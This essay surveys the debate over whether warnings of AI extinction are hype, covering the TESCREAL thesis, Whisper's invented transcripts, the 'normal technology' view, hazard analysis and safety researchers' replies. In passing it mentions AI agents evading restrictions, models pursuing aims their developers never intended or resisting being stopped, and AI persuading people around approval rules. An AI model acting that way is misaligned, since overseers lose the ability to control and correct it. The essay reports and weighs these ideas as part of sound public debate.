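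Critics who think the warnings advertise AI disagree about why anyone issues them. Some suspect a deliberate plan. Gil Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an episode of his podcast The Nerd Reich, asked whether the apocalyptic story was "just a massive marketing scheme" for seizing natural resources, winning defence contracts and consolidating power. If so, companies' internal papers should treat extinction as a message to put across and contain little sign that anyone is preparing for it. Warnings should cluster before product launches and share sales, and stop once they start to cost money. People who leave the industry should lose interest in the subject. Jacob Coxon, however, warned that AI could kill everyone when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

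Serazio writes that the hand-wringing about doomsday is part of the sale, "intentional or not", so his argument doesn't depend on anyone having planned it. Researchers could test his claim by giving one group of people the extinction statement to read and another group a plain description of the same companies' products. If he is right, the people who read the warning should rate the products as more capable and be more willing to pay for them or invest in them. The speaker's honesty should not weaken this effect and might even strengthen it, since people discount a sales pitch. Serazio could therefore be refuted by proof that warnings drive buyers away, but not by proof that Hinton or Coxon is sincere.

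In chapter six of *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna call doomers, who expect AI to bring catastrophe, and boosters, who expect it to bring abundance, "two sides of the same coin". They argue that both groups believe that the development of AI is inevitable, that the technology will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will do good in the end "if we play our cards right". Bender and Hanna consider the evidence for the doomers' scenarios "thin", or even nonexistent.

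Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quoted both passages that September in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a newsletter for readers alarmed by the news. They described a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god", so they were not accusing its members of lying. But they called the doomers' story "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech" and complained that policymakers were falling for it.

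If Bender and Hanna are right, doomers and boosters should have the same teachers and funders, move easily between the two camps, and assume that somebody will build AGI. Nothing about sales follows from their account alone. The account fits the heads of the AI companies fairly well, since they warn of extinction and keep building AI, but it fits the organisers of the pause letter less well, because people who think a technology is inevitable have little reason to ask governments to stop it.

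On Duran's podcast in November 2026, Gebru said she hears a "coded message" in the warnings about who should control AI: it will bring utopia if "the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" are in charge, and an apocalypse if the public makes the mistake of trusting anyone else. She recalled that when she asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than about climate change, he said climate change would not kill every single human, but AI could. Musk helped found OpenAI that year. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and three months later founded another AI company, xAI, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*.

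If people warn about AI in order to gain control of it, they can be expected to seek rules that leave them in charge, such as licences that only they can obtain, and to oppose any ban that would also bind them. Musk's conduct fits this, but the pause letter's central request does not, since a halt would have bound whichever laboratory was ahead. Nor does a plan that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. They took the warnings seriously and proposed that nobody should have superintelligent AI, not even developers seen as responsible. Their bill would permanently ban its development and temporarily pause advanced AI research, according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026).

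Gebru also connected the warnings with money. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts, and she felt they had been "amping up this rhetoric". She then said they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. Both remarks may be true, but if the same motive explains both selling shares and not selling them, it cannot be used to predict which a company will do.

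The four explanations can overlap. A chief executive might sincerely fear extinction, trust only his own company to prevent it, and raise its share price whenever he warns of it. He would fit every explanation except the marketing plan. Critics and their opponents both tend to treat evidence for one explanation as if it settled another. A safety researcher might show that the fear is sincere and think he has refuted the advertising charge, while a critic might show that Musk wants control of AI and think she has shown that warnings sell subscriptions.

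### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who once belonged to the longtermist movement, have tried to document the beliefs that doomers and boosters share. They call them the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of seven movements. Transhumanists want people to use technology to radically enhance their bodies and minds. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanist group. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses humanity. Modern cosmists hope that the descendants of humans will colonise space and re-engineer the universe. The rationalists are a community that formed around the blog LessWrong to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can. The last is longtermism, which Gebru and her co-authors had already criticised in their reply to the pause letter.

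The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, Torres explains that they and Gebru were writing a paper on the people who had shaped the pursuit of AGI and kept having to stop to list each person's affiliations. The standard example was Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and expected the singularity. He was close to Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, and to the rationalists. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation, and he helped to found longtermism.

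Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, introduced the term TESCREAL to a general audience in June 2023, and reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who promotes AI, had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. The paper appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, it draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock.

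People who worried about superintelligence helped to fund three of the companies that are trying to build it. Globaia's digest of the paper lists more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to work on superintelligent AI. DeepMind's founders won Thiel's backing after the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later turned out to have committed an enormous fraud.

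Some of the evidence about eugenics concerns the movements' origins. In 1957 Julian Huxley used the name transhumanism for the idea that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres distinguish a first wave of eugenicists, who tried to control which people had children, from a second, who hope to improve people by genetic engineering and other technology. They argue that the prejudices of the first wave have survived in the second. On an Extropian mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and members worried that the press might call them "neo-nazi". Gebru and Torres also point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ.

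According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres argue that the same people promise paradise from AGI that shares its makers' aims and predict doom from AGI that does not, while maintaining that the prize is worth the risk. A company that treats building AGI as a safety problem can then call itself an "AI safety" organisation while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which takes up their thesis, adds that the threat of apocalypse, rather than deterring these people from building AGI, "animates their quest to develop it first". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which companies and investors present developing AGI as an ethical obligation. Boosters and some doomers thus both present building AI as a duty. The paper quotes Andreessen, a booster who does not fear extinction, calling deaths that AI could have prevented,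 had it not been slowed down, "a form of murder".

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that Torres writes as if everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist may accept that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. But Brennan concedes that the thesis is partly right. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will largely determine it, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything because both believe in elections and free speech.

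Torres said in the Truthdig conversation that accelerationists and doomers have much the same vision of the future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. But whether to build AGI or stop it depends mostly on that probability, so the vision they share may do little to settle the question.

The label seems to cover some people who attack each other's central beliefs. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, calls Yudkowsky's thesis that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect". Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Torres could have made the same criticism. Yet Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the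 extinction statement and, according to Globaia, received $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy. Classifying people by their funding would place him inside the bundle, although he attacks one of its main ideas.

Gebru and Torres claim that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, not that everyone who works on it shares them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) states the thesis cautiously, describing "distinct but overlapping communities" from whose ideas the concern with alignment emerged. Their evidence supports that much. Torres has since broadened the label. A post that Torres reproduces in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) describes it as "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview". This definition is easier to defend but less informative about any particular person, and it explains little about sceptical signatories of the pause letter such as Gary Marcus.

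Torres's newer argument relies on Bostrom's definition of "existential risk." Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for anything that would prevent a cosmic future full of posthumans, so on his definition never building superintelligence would also be a catastrophe. Torres concludes that alignment, as the field's founders understood it, means getting an AI to bring about that utopia. This may be true of some founders, but it isn't true of everyone who worries about alignment now, since a person can want an AI to obey its operators, or simply not to kill them, without wanting that utopia. We also cannot judge whether the danger is real from the history of the idea. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics," also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists rightly still use.

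### Seymour, Ball and Serazio in the autumn of 2026

The advertising argument returned to the press in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation put extinction back in the news. The British writer Richard Seymour set it out in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), beginning with Vinsel's word "criti-hype". Despite the title, he did not doubt that Coxon and others like him believed what they said "in good faith". Shortly before, he had written on social media that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" that the industry had promoted for over a decade "as a PR game". The essay's argument is better, because it doesn't require hundreds of researchers to have been pretending for ten years.

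Seymour adds an argument about the word "goal". He writes that a language model is a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it, and that it has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may talk as if it had goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. For instance, they can say that a model in training has the "goal" of bringing its prediction as close as possible to the right answer, but this only describes a regularity that engineers have built in. Seymour says that Bostrom's argument treats the goal as a real cause that produces further goals, such as staying switched on. He thinks that criti-hype exploits this slip from a description to a cause.

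Seymour carefully defends the claim that extinction warnings attribute to language models something they lack. But his thermostat is an awkward example, because it has no inner life and its setting still causes the boiler to come on. Whether a program could do great damage depends on what it does when people try to stop it, and Seymour accepts that describing programs as having goals predicts their behaviour well in the circumstances researchers have tested. He would need to show that these predictions fail in the dangerous circumstances, and the absence of subjective experience does not show that.

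Seymour also asks why people would keep building something they think has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. "The risk is the justification," he answers: if conscientious people do not build it, worse people will. He traces this reasoning to the founding of OpenAI, whose backers wanted a rival to Google's DeepMind. His view here is much like Gebru's, that the warning is a way of claiming the right to control AI.

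Jacobin, a socialist magazine, published a reply by Leigh Phillips the next day. Phillips thought it reasonable to be suspicious of Silicon Valley after cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and recalled other predicted disasters that never came, from the millennium bug to black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. But Phillips wrote that the moral of the boy who cried wolf was not "that there's no such thing as wolves". False alarms make people slower to respond to a true one. The reply does not answer Serazio's version of the argument, since he can accept that the danger is real and still point out that those warning of it profit from the warnings.

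The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, was more interested in why people had believed Coxon. He found it odd that the resignation of a 27-year-old junior researcher had set off a political scramble, when Bostrom and others had made the same claims for years. He complained that the press had hardly examined where such claims come from and had assumed that the people who make the technology know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton said on the programme that an extinction risk above 10% was "not unreasonable".

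Ball argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so that the danger of those inventions becomes proof of their genius. He adds that the men now seem to believe the myth themselves, so his argument also doesn't require them to be lying. It is mainly about officials and journalists, who defer to the industry's experts, as the *Newsnight* interview clearly shows. His argument is weaker when he blames the industry for the whole story. The older warnings he mentions came from Bostrom, a philosopher, and Stephen Hawking, a physicist, neither of whom had an AI product to sell.

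Ball also maintains that the real objection to the warnings concerns their framing and has nothing to do with the probabilities. This is hard to accept, because if the chance of extinction within a decade really were one in ten, it would matter very little who had framed the discussion. The objection persuades only readers who already think the probability is much lower, and Ball would have to argue separately that it is.

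Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, made the argument in Fortune two days after Ball's article appeared. He opened by describing a rogue AI model, alarmed researchers and a call for a moratorium, then revealed that these events dated from March 2023. Investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since then. He wrote that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale, so a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He argued that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end humanity.

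The sequence he describes, a warning followed by heavy investment, fits his argument but is weak evidence for it. The models also improved a great deal in those years, which gave investors another reason to put money into AI.

Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the ones he describes, companies offer to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. This counts against the idea that companies are deliberately using fear to sell AI to customers, because in their own advertisements they try to make it seem helpful and familiar. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" with the public. If extinction warnings help sell anything, it is more likely to be shares to investors, who can profit from a frightening technology without liking it.

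## Unreliable automation as the alternative description of AI

Critics who think that warnings of doom advertise AI describe it instead as software that takes over particular tasks, often does them badly, and leaves some person or company answerable for the damage. They want the public to use this description too. Safety engineers have arrived at a related description in a different way. So have Narayanan and Kapoor, who called the pause letter criti-hype, although they think much better of the technology than Bender does.

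### Bender's questions about automation

In the autumn of 2023, Bender told a congressional roundtable on AI in the workplace that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. She recommended talking about "automation" instead. Lawmakers could then ask what a company is automating, who wants it automated and why, who benefits, and who is harmed. They could also ask how well the system works, who is accountable for its mistakes, what recourse people have if it harms them, and which existing laws already apply.

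Bender also sorted the systems by the kind of task they automate. Some make consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan or bail. Others classify things, for example by matching a face to a name, or make recommendations, such as the next video on a website. Ride-hailing apps automate access to human labour. Transcription and translation programs convert information from one form into another. Chatbots and image generators produce synthetic media.

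The main advantage of Bender's vocabulary is that it leads to questions a buyer or a regulator can answer. The insurer who wondered whether GPT-4 was an early version of a nonhuman mind had no way to find out. If she asks instead what it would automate, the answer is replies to letters about burst pipes. She can try it on last year's letters, count the replies that promise cover the policy excludes, and decide who will pay for those promises.

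Calling AI "automation" doesn't settle how capable it is. An autopilot is automation, and it works well. A program that finds proofs or breaks into computers automates the work of a mathematician or a hacker, whether it does that work well or badly. Very powerful AI could also be called automation, so critics need separate evidence that the automation is unreliable.

### Four ways in which AI products fail

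Much of that evidence comes from Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, which journalists had helped compile, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or data-driven had reportedly caused harm by failing. They then grouped the cases by what had gone wrong.

Some products are designed to do something impossible. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would predict whether somebody was a criminal from a photograph of their face. Opponents replied that faces and crime are connected only through the biases of the people who decide whom to treat as a criminal. If they are right, better engineering would not help, because a face does not show whether somebody is a criminal.

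Other products fail at feasible tasks because of bad engineering. In 2011 Idaho began building a formula to limit Medicaid assistance to people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some recipients suffered sudden, drastic cuts. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state had calculated them, officials answered that the formula was a trade secret. A court ordered them to disclose it, which revealed that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. Officials who heard appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result, so recipients had little recourse.

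A product can also pass its tests but fail when people use it in ways its designers did not plan for. Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which made false matches much more likely.

The remaining failures are false claims about what a product does. The start-up ScaleFactor told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants, and raised money from investors with the same claim. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Austin and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again.

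These cases show how AI products go wrong but not how often, since Raji and colleagues looked only at failures and nobody had counted the products that worked. All of the cases predate ChatGPT, though a few involved language models, including one in Google's search engine. When somebody asked what to do during a seizure, the search engine returned advice on what not to do, because the model could not handle the word "not".

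Raji and colleagues complained that nearly everybody who discusses AI assumes that it works. They applied Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to their own field as well. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, usually check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but seldom whether it can identify good employees, so they may judge software fair even if it is useless for hiring.

They called fears of losing control of highly intelligent AI "extremely premature". They wrote that anyone who fears AI will work too well must suppose "that it works at all". They thought such people imagined that the industry could get AI to carry out any clearly declared objective, and that the only difficulty was choosing a good one.

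This describes some older thought experiments about superintelligence, but it does not fit the argument that training may leave a system with aims its developers never intended. In that case the developers have failed to make the system do what they wanted, and Raji and colleagues could classify that as an engineering failure. A system that is useless for its intended purpose can still be good at something else. Idaho's formula, for example, measured disabled people's needs poorly but cut their benefits very effectively.

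### Invented passages in Whisper transcripts

Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, converts speech into text. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), OpenAI said Whisper had near "human level robustness and accuracy", but more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers told the agency that it was prone to making up chunks of text or whole sentences. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of the problem.

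The researchers used recorded interviews in which people retold fairy tales, described pictures or talked about their lives. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long and ten seconds on average. They ran every clip through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They had noticed that invented text usually changes from one run to the next, while the real words stay the same. So they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand.

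One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper turned this into a recipe with a mixing bowl and softened butter, and in May into one with egg wash. Another speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added a "terror knife" and several killings.

Whisper invented text for 187 of the 13,140 clips, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 of 26,280 transcripts contained invented text, or about 1.2%. The researchers' headline figure is "roughly 1%". They classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. In 19% of the 312, the invented words involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In 13% they included false names, relationships or states of health, and in 8% they imitated an authority, for example by sending the reader to a website. Some transcripts had more than one of these faults.

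If a hospital made 10,000 transcripts of clips like these, at a rate of 1%, 100 would contain invented text, and 38 of those would be harmful. But a hospital is more likely to transcribe whole consultations, and a ten-minute consultation contains about sixty such clips. If each clip had an independent 1% chance of invented text, about 55% of consultations would have none (0.99^60). About 4,500 of 10,000 consultations would contain at least one invented passage, and about 2,000 a harmful one.

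These larger numbers illustrate how a small error rate accumulates and are not a forecast. Errors may cluster in a few recordings, and Whisper may behave differently when it transcribes a full conversation. Forty-one per cent of the clips came from people with aphasia, a far larger share than among patients in most hospitals. "Harmful" describes the content of the text, not an injury to anybody. A doctor who reads "Thank you for watching!" at the end of a patient's notes will probably delete it, but she could easily overlook an invented symptom that sounds plausible, and she cannot check it if the hospital has deleted the recording.

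Whisper also invented text more often for speakers with aphasia, in 1.7% of their clips compared with 1.2% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. People with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their recorded time contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper works somewhat like ChatGPT and supplies likely words when the audio provides little information. The usual measure of transcription accuracy, the share of words a program gets wrong, would not distinguish invented sentences from misheard words. A reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but has no way to tell that Whisper invented a whole sentence.

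When the researchers ran the 187 clips through Whisper again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated it, Whisper still invented text for only 12. They found no invented text in the output of services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. The comparison is biased in the competitors' favor, because the researchers had chosen those clips for Whisper's failures and did not look for clips on which another service might fail. Still, it shows that such errors were not inevitable in automatic transcription.

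The 1% rate is out of date, but the fault persists. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.88% for the same version on other recordings without speech. They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the program's internal activity as it ran, which slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech.

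Newer programs do better on audio without speech but still fail often. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four recent speech recognisers invented text for between 25% and 36% of files containing only noise, while the researchers' own system did so for 4.5%. These figures can't be compared with Koenecke and colleagues' 1%, because all the clips in that study contained speech. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of recordings, as the gap between 40.3% and 86.88% for one program shows.

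Many people still use Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other recognisers on its transcripts, so a defect in Whisper can spread to programs with different names. This supports the critics' view that AI's failures deserve attention even after better systems exist, since a hospital may keep using software it bought three years ago.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

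Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offered this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They did not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

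The prediction rests on a distinction between inventing something and changing society with it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then use the product to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt their habits and rules to it, which might lead to extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

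The later stages are slow because a more intelligent model does little to speed up the work of adopting it. OpenAI can offer a hospital a better transcription model overnight, but the hospital must still connect it to its records, train its staff, satisfy its lawyers and decide who checks the notes. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

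*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* developed the argument in September 2025. It reported that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures support the claim that adoption was slow up to 2025, but they are too old to show how fast people have adopted the much more capable systems released since.

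Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety, and they note that a reader could accept either argument without the other. They think people can control AI without first solving the alignment problem. Benefits and risks both arise when someone deploys a system, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to limit what it can do. They can withhold access, monitor the system and require a person's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

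Because the effects of AI on society are hard to foresee, they want governments to aim for resilience, the capacity to absorb damage and adapt to it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesman from a phisher, so filters that block phishing emails are a more reliable defence. Governments can strengthen these filters without knowing which model a phisher will use.

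Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn any of this. In the guide they restated the thesis more cautiously and called its core "almost tautological", since they only ask people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They renamed their newsletter, formerly AI Snake Oil, and planned a book for 2027. They also conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

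The guide warns people who had warmed to the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This position is consistent, and AI's recent successes in mathematics therefore do not refute it. But it also makes their prediction hard to test in the short run, because only a rapid change in the economy or a failure of control would count against it.

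*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not make AI a normal technology, continuous with earlier ones. The writer thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "deeply wrong" to call AI a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but suspects that their policy conclusions may be correct. The disagreement matters more for safety than for the economy, because slow adoption by hospitals and farms would not prevent harm from a single capable system that its developers had failed to contain.

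Bender and Hanna share Narayanan and Kapoor's dislike of talk about superintelligence but disagree with them about what AI is good for. Bender and Hanna liken ChatGPT to a Magic 8 Ball, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor call themselves "enthusiastic early adopters", deny that they are sceptics and expect AI to become far more advanced. They argue that even an unreliable system is useful for catching errors, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion can ignore a bad one. They also think doctors should "definitely" explore automatic transcription, though they accept it has risks.

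This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's position more robust than Bender and Hanna's. If language models turn out to reason well, the comparison with a Magic 8 Ball is wrong, but the argument about hospitals and lawyers is unaffected. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss warnings about powerful AI as fantasies about a text generator, so they have to show that institutions can cope with such AI.

### Hazards in a defined use

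Engineers who work on aircraft, railways and power stations have long had methods for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argued that AI developers had borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. She wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits and published it two weeks before the date on the pause letter.

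Khlaaf's main proposal is to assess an AI system for a defined use. The designers of automated cars already do this with an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a car should work properly, because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. For an AI system, assessors would specify the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could cause harm, the groups at particular risk, and the assets to protect. They would then go through the combinations of these and list the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm.

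For each hazard, the assessors estimate how severe the harm would be, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and how likely it is, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf's example is a program that detects skin cancer but was trained on too few pictures of darker skin. It may mistake a cancer for something harmless, and she rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessors then propose remedies and repeat the rating until no unacceptable risk remains.

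Her method would give different results for Whisper depending on where it is used. An invented sentence does little harm in the captions of a cookery video, but on a stroke ward, where patients pause often, it may put a false symptom in somebody's records. The hospital could not learn about this risk from Whisper's average accuracy. To guard against it, the hospital could require staff to keep the recordings and check any text that appears during a silence.

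Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment. She argues that an aligned system does what people intend, which engineers would call meeting its requirements. Safety means preventing harm to people and their surroundings, including harm from a system that works as its makers intended. She complains that developers who equate the two can neglect safety while claiming to have addressed it.

Her method is difficult to apply to language models, as she acknowledges. Engineers know how often a valve sticks because they have watched thousands of valves. Nobody has comparable figures for a new model, because its design "determines only how it learns", not what it learns, so the letter in a rating such as 2B may be little more than a guess. A general-purpose model also has too many uses to list. Khlaaf therefore proposes assessing each intended use before allowing it, as aviation authorities approve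 a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general. This would work for a transcription service but is harder for an AI agent, which chooses its own steps and may take one that no assessor anticipated.

### Documentation, liability and testing

People who describe AI as unreliable automation tend to want it held to the laws that already govern other products. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," Raji and colleagues wrote. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading product claim without proving that the company meant to deceive. It can also act against a practice that causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Buyers can rely on implied warranties that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose, and they can sue for fraud if the seller knowingly lied.

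Liability for defective products would help people who never bought the software, such as a patient whose notes contain an invented diagnosis. By 2022, however, no American court had held anyone liable for defective software under that law. Judges had doubted that software is a "product", and testing cannot guarantee that a complex program is free of bugs. Raji and colleagues answered that their cases were much simpler, because a court need not decide how much testing is enough when the product could never have done its job.

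They also wanted companies to document and audit their systems before release, and public bodies to demand proof of performance before buying. Koenecke and colleagues made similar requests on a smaller scale, asking OpenAI to warn Whisper's users about invented text, change the default settings to reduce randomness, and involve people with aphasia in the design. Bender's demand that companies disclose their training data would also help, because outside testers who know what a model learned from can better predict where it may fail.

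Supporters of product testing disagree about methods. Raji and colleagues recommended an aerospace technique in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. Khlaaf argued that such techniques suit hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and fails again whenever the same conditions return. She preferred methods that examine the whole system, including the people who operate it.

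In a review in Jotwell, an online journal, a legal scholar argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic policies does not count against these rules, because it does not extend to laws on the harm AI already does, such as misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. The guide supports this reading, since it lists malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices among the reasons doctors are unlikely to use AI recklessly.

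### Harm from systems that work

The main objection to describing AI as unreliable automation is that some of the worst harm may come from AI that works. If facial recognition never made a mistake, the police would not arrest the wrong man because of it, but a government could find everyone who attended a protest. A program that reliably finds flaws in software is more useful to a criminal than one that usually fails. People who expect AI to fail may be slow to prepare for systems like these, and each improvement will seem to weaken the case for regulating them.

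Raji and colleagues would reply that they only want to ask first whether a product works. They called this a "necessary first step" and described fears about misuse as legitimate but often premature. That order was sensible for the products they studied but is less so for a technology that improves quickly. Governments may need years to write a law, and a fear that was premature in 2022 may be timely when the law takes effect.

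Bender can point out that her questions apply equally to automation that works. Asking who benefits from perfect facial recognition, and whom it harms, soon brings up the harm to protesters. She and Hanna have objected to surveillance as well as to wrongful arrests. Their vocabulary can therefore describe harm by people who use effective AI. It is less suited to describing harm that nobody chose, because Bender treats it as a fantasy that a system could pursue something its operators do not want.

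Khlaaf has the best answer in principle, because in her field a hazard analysis starts with what a system does when it meets its specification. For example, a chemical plant can poison a river while running as designed. An assessor using her method could list both "the program finds a flaw in a hospital's network" and "the program invents a symptom" as hazards. But the method relies on a defined use and a rough idea of how likely each hazard is, and developers of the most capable general systems can't supply either with much confidence.

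Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become powerful but argue that society can limit the damage. They say many of the limits on AI systems are "external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by becoming more intelligent. A bank's rule that two employees must approve a large transfer still applies when a very intelligent program requests the transfer. The argument is convincing as long as the program cannot persuade both employees or get around the rule. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Incidents in which AI agents have evaded restrictions are therefore better evidence against their position than any test score.

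Product law has a further weakness as a response to this objection. Liability encourages a company to be careful because the company expects to pay for the damage it does. A company whose AI invented a diagnosis can compensate the patient, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than it was worth, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim. Most of these laws also apply only once a company has sold a product or somebody has been injured. Requiring tests before deployment would help more, but only if the law also covered models that a company builds for its own use and never sells.

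## How safety researchers answer on motive and profit

Safety researchers answer the advertising charge mainly by defending the motives of the people who warn. The blogger Scott Alexander made this defense at length in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), after AI companies had begun to suggest a coordinated slowdown. He writes that cynics suspect the companies of hyping their products, drawing attention away from present harms, or trying to persuade governments to trust only a few large, well-connected firms with AI. He thinks the last suspicion is the most popular.

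Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the companies' heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb".

### Experts outside the companies

Alexander starts with the three men who won the Turing Award in 2018 for inventing deep learning, the method behind language models. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Bengio began campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, the third, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If talk of extinction were a good way to sell AI, LeCun would have more reason to use it than Bengio would.

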